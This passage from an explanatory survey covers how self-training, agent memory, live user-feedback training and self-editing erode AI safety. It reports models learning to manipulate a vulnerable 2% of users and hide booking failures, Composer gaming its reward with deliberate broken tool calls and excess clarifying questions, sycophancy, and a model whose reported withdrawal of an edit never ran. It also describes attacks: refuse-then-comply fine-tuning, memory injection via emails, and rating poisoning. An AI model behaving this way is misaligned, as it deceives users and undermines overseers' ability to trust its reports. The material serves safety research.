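| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The last column covers 160 requests, so the smaller coding model's refusals fell from 50 to one. The researchers repeated the self-training on two of the models, testing them every ten steps, and safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The first two models in the table were base versions, which normally have not had safety training, so their decline may not be a loss of that training.

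Shao and colleagues found no explicitly harmful content in the problems and solutions that the smaller coding model had generated. They then fine-tuned the original model directly on the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its rate of safe answers fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original method. They suggest that the pressure to improve at the task may be the main cause of the decline. The result at least indicates that safety can decline without a reward signal.

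SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures, became less safe in a similar way. Across 140 test cases, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tests meant to keep out bots. The overall figure is more reliable than these category figures because each category had only about 14 cases.

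### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in areas unrelated to code. This differs from a loss of refusals, which may lead a model to help someone who asks for something harmful. A model with emergent misalignment may produce harmful content even in response to an ordinary question.

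*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) studied this in models that take both images and text. In one example, a model trained on a narrow set of face images answered a general question about an unrelated picture by describing a skydiving scene. An automated judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, its answer to the same question relied on stereotypes and scored 55. In this case, the harmless examples reduced the damage but did not fully undo it.

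Shao and colleagues point out that Betley's team deliberately trained on insecure examples, whereas the data in their own self-training experiment was harmless. In a live system, ordinary training data can include insecure examples. A coding assistant that trains on its users' programs will take in some insecure code that nobody selected, and the risk will depend partly on how much of the update that code makes up.

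### Experience that rewards finishing the task

Safety can decline even when a model's weights don't change. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. Its model, a version of Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion weights, worked through 50 software problems in three rounds. The researchers then gave the model the resulting strategies along with the 160 requests for malicious code.

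With the memory, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of requests ended in neither. The memory also raised the share of software problems solved from 46% to 60%, so a developer who looked only at performance would want to keep it.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records showed that one type of action had earned high ratings, but a new request called for something else. For example, a medical agent whose records showed high ratings for reassurance advised someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the seven models acted unsafely in any case without the records, but with them they responded unsafely 71.8% of the time on average over three runs. The table gives the number of unsafe responses in one run, as judged by a language model. Human judges disagreed with its judgements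 on at most two cases per model tested.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Greater ability did not protect the models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash version. Some models did better when the danger was obvious. Claude, for example, told the gunshot victim to call an ambulance and explained that the low ratings for such advice probably came from cases that were not emergencies. Because the researchers designed the records to mislead, the results measure how readily models follow bad experience, not how often they would encounter it.

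The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, an agent using Qwen2.5 72B stayed stable until about round 60, when it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that change their tools or the order of their work. After one system optimised its steps for coding, its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new arrangement generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed, which could be the most harmful. In another test, agents made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of these cases ended unsafely. That test had no earlier version for comparison, so it shows careless use of tools but does not establish that safety declined.

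*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether memories of harmless tasks alone would have the same effect. The agents copied relevant notes into the prompt for each new task, and their weights stayed frozen. In the first design, the agent wrote its notes in advance, from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks, and kept them fixed. In the second, it added notes as it worked. The agents retrieved three notes at each step. The table shows the share of harmful tests in which an attack succeeded, before and after adding the fixed notes. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench were the web tests, and SafeAgentBench simulated a household.

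| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
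| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

BrowserART has only 100 tests, so Claude's increase there amounts to six cases. The consistency across models and tests is stronger evidence than any single figure. When the agents kept adding notes, the success rate rose early and never returned to its starting level. Qwen3 32B's rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% in the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps.

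Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to a bias in the notes towards action. One household task was to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The agent retrieved advice to focus on its main goal and avoid distractions, which is sensible for most chores. Annotators reviewed cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For every model on BrowserART, they attributed at least 82% of these cases to advice about how to act.

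On the household tests, between 18% and 39% of such cases reflected greater competence rather than a weaker habit of refusing. The notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could finish a task it had previously failed for technical reasons.

The researchers also tested whether a longer prompt alone caused the decline. Attacks on GPT-4o in BrowserART succeeded 51% of the time with notes added during use, 38% with equally long general instructions instead, and 37% with neither. The content of the notes therefore mattered. But the general instructions included extra clarifications and constraints, which may have encouraged caution. For Claude, they lowered the household success rate from 30.1% to 26.8%. Retrieving more notes at a time made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

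### Evidence that safety can last

In Plaut's experiments, agents kept most of their safety through later training, which Plaut had expected to undo it. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 milligrams before safety training and asked the user for the amount afterwards.

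All 19 open-weight models in the study were fairly unsafe from the start, and usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore gave four of them, with 7 to 14 billion weights, new safety training before training them for helpfulness. Both stages used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely. Each model trained on half the tasks and took its tests on the other half. Separate scores for safety and helpfulness ran from 0 to 3. The measure of how much safety survived was

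persistence = [safety(S then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)]

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. Suppose a model scores 1.4 after H only, 2.6 after S only and 2.4 after both. Its persistence is 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The actual average was 84% at both training strengths tested, with results for individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. When the order was reversed, only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gains survived safety training on average.

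The main difference from the earlier work is what counts as safe. In the studies of harmless fine-tuning, a safe model refuses harmful requests, and training on helpful answers tends to weaken that behaviour. In ToolEmu, an agent that gathers information before acting can get full marks for both safety and helpfulness, so training for one need not undo the other. Plaut suggests a similar explanation. The use of agents does not explain the difference in results, because Plaut cites studies in which later training did weaken search agents' refusals.

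The result also comes from only one later round of training, on the same kind of task as the safety training. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case safety would have persisted because little had changed.

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found that ordinary tasks can even make agents safer. They gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, each after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks in the same session. Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely 5.7% of the time with no earlier tasks, 38.8% after one and 57.8% after 20. Gemma 4 26B, the safest model, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%.

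To find the cause, the researchers kept the ordinary requests but replaced the agents' real work with short replies such as "Sure, I can help." Safety still improved, so they concluded that the requests mattered more than the agents' responses. They suggest that a run of ordinary tasks brings out more careful behaviour as an agent.

Some of the safety improvement with replaced replies may come from inactivity, which makes an agent safe but useless. Llama 3.3 70B scored 86% on safety with these replies and 62% after real work, but models given the replies also tended to stop using their tools. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a separate test of tool use fell from 78% to 50%. After real work, scores on the tool tests changed by at most eight points and rose about as often as they fell, so inactivity does not explain the safety improvement after real work.

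Sun and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used Agent-SafetyBench but got opposite results. In Sun's study, earlier tasks raised the safety rate by eight points on average, while in Zhao's, stored notes raised the attack success rate by about two to seven points. The studies differed in their models, their judges and the earlier material they gave the agents. Sun's agents saw a record of recent tasks, which may have made the harmful request stand out. Zhao's agents saw advice on how to complete similar tasks, which was more likely to encourage action.

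The improvement from earlier tasks also ends with the session, so it isn't continual learning. An agent with persistent memory may be least safe at the start of a new session, when its notes are loaded but it has not yet done any ordinary work. Neither study tested how the two effects combine.

### Repairs and what they cost

An obvious fix is to include safety examples in each update. None of these studies tested this over a series of routine updates, but they tried several related methods.

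| Repair | Effect on safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training after self-training (Shao and colleagues) | Safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, against 64.0% originally | Extra computing, outside data and human supervision |
| Telling the agent that its memories are only for reference (Shao and colleagues) | Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, against 99.4% without memory | No loss on 50 software problems |
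| Adding refusals to memory (Zhao and colleagues) | Prevented much of the rise in successful attacks | Fewer harmless tasks completed |
| Fine-tuning on refusals and harmless tool use (Sun and colleagues) | High safety on three benchmarks | Score on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64.0% to 17.0% |
| Completing ordinary tasks at the start of a session (Sun and colleagues) | Safe actions rose by 9 to 52 percentage points after 20 tasks | Changes of −4 to +5 points on multi-step tool tasks |

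The first repair used 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers and recovered about 70% of the model's small loss on HarmBench. The instruction about memories took less effort but recovered only about a quarter of the much larger loss of refusals. In the 40 cases with misleading records, the same approach reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Mixing different kinds of training examples did not guarantee a good balance. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 18,749 examples, including successful tool use, but the model still largely stopped calling its tools. Plaut trained models on safety and helpfulness at the same time, but gains in one still tended to come with losses in the other. Fewer suitable training pairs were available for this combined goal, so a larger dataset might do better. A developer who adds safety examples to an update therefore needs to measure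 how often the model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

*Safety Offset Learning* describes an attack called NOICE, which defeats any defence that acts only on the first tokens of a response. NOICE trains a model on harmless requests paired with answers that first refuse and then comply, so the model keeps its cautious opening but goes on to help.

The last repair in the table needs no training. Sun and colleagues recommend that an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before a user interacts with it. The provider has to keep those tasks in the conversation, where they take up space, and repeat the process for every new session. The repair also leaves the agent's stored notes unchanged.

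## What users teach the system, by accident and on purpose

A system that trains on its users' reactions learns to do whatever those users reward. Most people approve of an answer because they like it, and they can like an answer that is wrong or harmful. A few people may rate answers dishonestly to change what the system tells everyone else.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

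OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User ratings can teach a system to flatter if they make up too much of its reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.54. If they make up half, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training begins to favour flattery.

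OpenAI did not publish the real weights or separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and newer data. It had seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so generally.

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy for several reasons. The model did well on standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In a trial, a small number of real users seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for the same kind of rating, so the trial was unlikely to expose the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

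The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took only about a day because OpenAI still had the old snapshot.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems such as deception or flaws in personality, even when user trials looked good.

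### Learning which users to manipulate

Months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on approval could change a model's behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also supplied the ratings. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings and used the new version in the next round.

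They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from single ratings and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. For each rated answer, it tries to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(f β [r − z₀])

The term f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since the training round began, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall. β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as the answer becomes more likely. The formula does not include whether the answer was true or why the user liked it.

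The researchers first assumed that every user would reward harmful behaviour if it pleased them. The model learned such behaviour within a few rounds in four settings:

- As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- As a booking assistant, it hid errors in its booking tool, which users couldn't see. It claimed that bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of travelling.
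- When users were unsure about a harmful act, it left out the risks and made them more likely to go ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares.

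Training favours targeting because it raises overall approval. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart and give each what it approves of gets 100%, which would look like a two-point improvement in a user trial.

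Each simulated user had a written background, and the backgrounds of the vulnerable group implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model still targeted these users when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, so it could use other cues. In a real product, saved memories could supply such cues.

When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Someone checking that reasoning for hostile intentions might therefore have found little to object to. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence about the model's aims.

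The experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues describe the setting about harmful acts as unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, though these are still small. The 2% figure shows that a small group can be enough when its members give consistent ratings, but it isn't an estimate of how many real people would reward manipulation.

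### Cursor's live training

Cursor trains two coding products on live user reactions and can update both several times a day. One is Tab, its autocomplete model, which handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

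0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

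The second product, Composer, is an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It releases the new version only if tests show no significant decline. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

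Composer also learned two kinds of reward hacking. In one, it exploited Cursor's practice of discarding any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, which meant a broken call never received a bad score. Composer began making broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A real attempt with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

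The other hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but nothing in the reward kept Composer from asking more and more of them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. In Tab, by contrast, a score of zero for doing nothing is useful because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer.

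Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training than in simulations, but also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when the model fails to do the job. This is plausible for failures that users can see quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and a security flaw may take months to cause trouble. In the booking experiment, the simulated customers gave good ratings to a failed booking because they couldn't see the error.

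Removing users from the process would not end reward hacking either. Cursor also encountered it while training a later model, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks scored by software tests.

### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known case of users deliberately corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within a day, Tay was posting racist and other offensive messages.

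Before Tay, Microsoft had released XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with about 40 million users. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised for Tay's messages and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. It said they had exploited a weakness it had overlooked, although it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious users.

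Microsoft did not say what Tay's weakness was. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), Tay repeated some of the messages at users' request and generated others itself. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. Repeating a phrase on request involves no learning, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests.

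### One user's ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a less visible attack, in which one user changes a model's answers for everyone through ratings alone. The attacker gets the model to give a false answer some of the time, then rates that answer up and the true answer down. They can't write training examples or edit the model's answers. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model can also give the false answer when other people ask about the subject normally.

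The main tests used Zephyr 7B, an open model, and 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 10% of the examples, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary feedback. The researchers trained the model with KTO, then measured how often it chose the attacker's answer over a correct or safe one, and how often it gave that answer to an open question.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen from two options | Given in answer to an open question |
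|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The two results for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack. Under the weaker version, the model chose the truth about half the time, as it would by guessing randomly between two options. That version therefore removed the model's preference for the truth without creating one for the falsehood.

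The attack on open-ended answers was most effective for code. The model could already write both safe and unsafe versions of a program, so the attack only had to change which one it tended to produce. Teaching it a new falsehood took far more data. With 10,000 examples, half of them the attacker's, the model gave false answers to open-ended questions 16% of the time.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. They did not test poisoned ratings mixed with millions of ordinary ones, as might happen in a large product.

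The training method also made a large difference. With direct preference optimisation, the figures were 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on the open-ended questions. These effects are much smaller than those of KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. All the models tested were open, and commercial providers may have safeguards that the experiments did not include.

### Planted memories

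An attacker can also poison an agent's memory, which doesn't require the developer to train on anything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises much of the earlier research for assuming that the attacker can write to the memory directly or use the victim's account. A more realistic attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent that saves the instruction may follow it in later sessions, when the original text is no longer present.

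*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outsider. An agent that saves this preference could leak every invoice from then on, whereas an agent without memory might leak one.

The benchmark contains 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team messaging. In each series, the attacker adds text to one tool result and does nothing more. The agent continues with ordinary tasks, starting each session with a fresh conversation and whatever its memory system retrieves. Some series begin with about 500 harmless messages already processed into memory, to test whether a large history buries the planted text.

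Two measures describe the damage after the session with the planted text:

reach = series with at least one affected later session / all series

task reach = affected later sessions / all later sessions

Suppose there are ten series with eight later sessions each. If the planted text affects one session in every series, reach is 100% and task reach is 12.5%. If it affects all eight sessions in a single series, both are 10%. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a developer needs both.

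Yang and colleagues also distinguish persistence, in which the original note survives, from propagation, in which the agent writes new notes that contain the instruction. Propagation can happen when an agent follows the instruction and then saves a record of what it did. Deleting the original note would not remove these copies.

All five memory systems in the study were susceptible to planted text, some much more than others. Rewording the text to suit each system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%, so testing with a single fixed text can make some systems look safer than they are.

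Commercial assistants have a similar weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside text could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models save false memories about a user. These attacks normally harm the person or team who uses that memory, while poisoned weights can affect everyone who uses the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, so developers can't remove the risk just by improving the memory.

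### Capping each person's influence

Private training limits how much any one person's data can change the model's weights, which limits both what the model can leak about that person and how much that person can poison it.

The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* explains why the usual method of private training, which limits the length of gradients and adds noise, works against poisoned examples. These examples tend to produce unusually large gradients that point in different directions from ordinary ones, so both the limit and the noise weaken their effect.

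Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a limit that holds for any attack. Suppose a training method satisfies differential privacy at level ε for each account, and an attacker controls k accounts. Then

Pr[bad result with the attacker's data] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[bad result with honest data]

This is the group privacy rule, applied to people who work together to corrupt the model.

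The table shows how quickly the protection weakens at ε = 0.5 for a bad result that would otherwise have a 0.1% chance.

| Accounts acting together | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 14 | 1,097 | No limit |

An attacker with one account can achieve very little, but ten accounts can raise the probability by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. With 14 accounts, the guarantee no longer rules out certain success. At ε = 0.1, ten accounts could raise the probability by a factor of only 2.7, and the attacker would need 70 accounts to reach the point where certain success is possible. As with leakage, the stricter setting requires more noise.

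The cap must also cover everything an account contributes, across all updates. In the main tests by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker supplied 200 ratings, so a guarantee of ε = 0.5 for each rating would allow a combined factor of e¹⁰⁰. The provider must also make it hard for one person to open many accounts, because the formula treats each account as a separate contributor.

Live systems may use much looser settings. For example, the guarantees for Gboard's correction models allow a factor of at least 164 for even a single phone. The real protection may be better than this worst case. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two standard kinds of private model. The attacks did less damage than the theory allowed, though they succeeded once the attacker could change enough of the data. A better attack might come closer to the theoretical limit.

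*Truth Serum* (2022) found that attackers can poison a model's training data to make it reveal more about other people's records. Differential privacy, which caps how much any one person's data can affect the model, still protects those people because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

Capping each user's influence on training, however strictly, would not have prevented the sycophantic update to GPT-4o if millions of people had each slightly preferred flattery. A cap also does not stop planted memories.

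### Filters, delays and tests

Developers can try to remove bad examples before training. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, review the conversations and discard those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

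Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Filters may be less useful against dishonest ratings. A false headline about the stock market looks much like a true one, and the rating is only a thumbs-up. A provider might do better to look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same claim. This could catch a careless attacker, but an attacker with many accounts could spread the ratings among them.

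Yang and colleagues cite research in which memory filters accepted notes that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them. *Hidden in Memory* found that instructions telling a model to resist false memories worked inconsistently, and that detectors reading the model's internal activity did better. The best detectors had a 93% to 99% chance of scoring an attacked example above a normal one. Detectors adapted from one model to another scored 74% to 85% on the same measure, so a developer would probably need to build a new one for each model.

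Delaying an update gives the developer time to look for coordinated accounts, but this only helps if someone finds and removes the poisoned ratings. Waiting for more ordinary feedback may not help much either, given how well the false financial news survived dilution. Delays also make live training harder. Jackson and colleagues want data from the version they are training, because older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

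Held-out tests, which use questions kept out of training, can detect a general decline but miss a specific one. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same while the model learned falsehoods. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples to training improved some scores without making the therapy model much safer.

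They recommend checking the model on the kinds of conversation it trained on, which normally only the developer can do. If a model might target vulnerable users, the developer could also ask it the same question with different user backgrounds and compare the answers, because an average over all users would hide the difference.

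## Changes that a system makes to itself and passes on

Defences against poisoning mostly examine what users send in, so they help less when the system itself chooses what an update contains. A model can write its own training material or edit its own weights, and an agent with the right tools can retrain the model it runs on. Later copies of the model inherit the change, along with any private data or new behaviour that came with it.

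### Training notes that a model writes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model prepare its own training material with a method called SEAL:

1. The model reads something new, such as a document.
2. It writes a "self-edit", which can restate the content in different ways and set training options.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the self-edit.

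Reinforcement learning first teaches the model to write self-edits that improve its results after training. MIT News reports that Zweiger compared a good self-edit to a study sheet, and that the model can also choose its learning rate and the number of training rounds. The model controls what goes into the update, but the usual training formula still determines how each weight changes.

In a system that learned this way from its users' conversations, the notes it writes for itself could make leaks more likely. Suppose Hannah mentions her top price for the warehouse once, and the model writes five notes about it and trains on each four times. The model has then trained on the price 20 times, and repetition makes data easier to extract and slower to fade. Private training that protects each note at ε would protect Hannah's message only at the weaker level of 5ε, unless the developer counted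 all five notes as one record.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights without any training. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace that blocked training tools. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare its answers with and without an edit. The copy that wrote the edits stayed unchanged throughout.

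The model's main fault was that it often failed to stop. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. In one session, it compared its internal activity on answers that finished and answers that did not, and found the average direction, u, in which they differed. It then changed two grids of weights in one layer by the rule

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

This shrinks the layer's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged, so an output of 10 in that direction becomes 9.5. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

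In a second version of the experiment, the researchers' software tested each finished edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The table shows all eight reported sessions, with changes calculated from unrounded figures.

| Session | Decision | Accuracy on new problems | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | 57.8% | +0.5 points, not statistically significant |
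| 2 | Submitted | 61.3% | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept no edit after its own tests | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew after the reserved test | – | – |
| 8 | Submitted | 63.8% | +6.6 points |

The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers, which would make those layers forget earlier text faster, according to the model's explanation. The share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

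Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains in accuracy did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues say that accuracy rose over the sessions and never fell, but if session 8 had come first, the next submission would have made the model worse.

Smaller versions of the model did badly. The version with 2 billion weights made no edits. After editing itself, the 4-billion version solved none of the problems in its own tests, and it eventually withdrew its edits. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

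Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-improve emerges with scale, but their comparison was uneven. The smaller models each had one session on their own weights, with an answer limit of 16,384 tokens. With that limit, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit. It improved itself only in sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which allowed more tests.

A repair task gives better evidence that model size matters. The researchers overwrote part of one layer in a copy of each model with random numbers, which left the copies unable to solve any problems. The undamaged 27-billion-parameter model found the fault in its copy and restored accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The smaller models did not restore any accuracy. Correcting only the faulty part would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so the larger model's repair also included harmful changes.

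In its first session, the 27-billion-parameter model decided to withdraw its edit, but the code for doing so never ran and the edit stayed in storage. To catch this failure, a supervisor would have to check the stored weights as well as the model's final message.

*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports finding no independent replication of the preprint's claim by 26 November 2026. Two other papers from that month tested self-editing in different ways.

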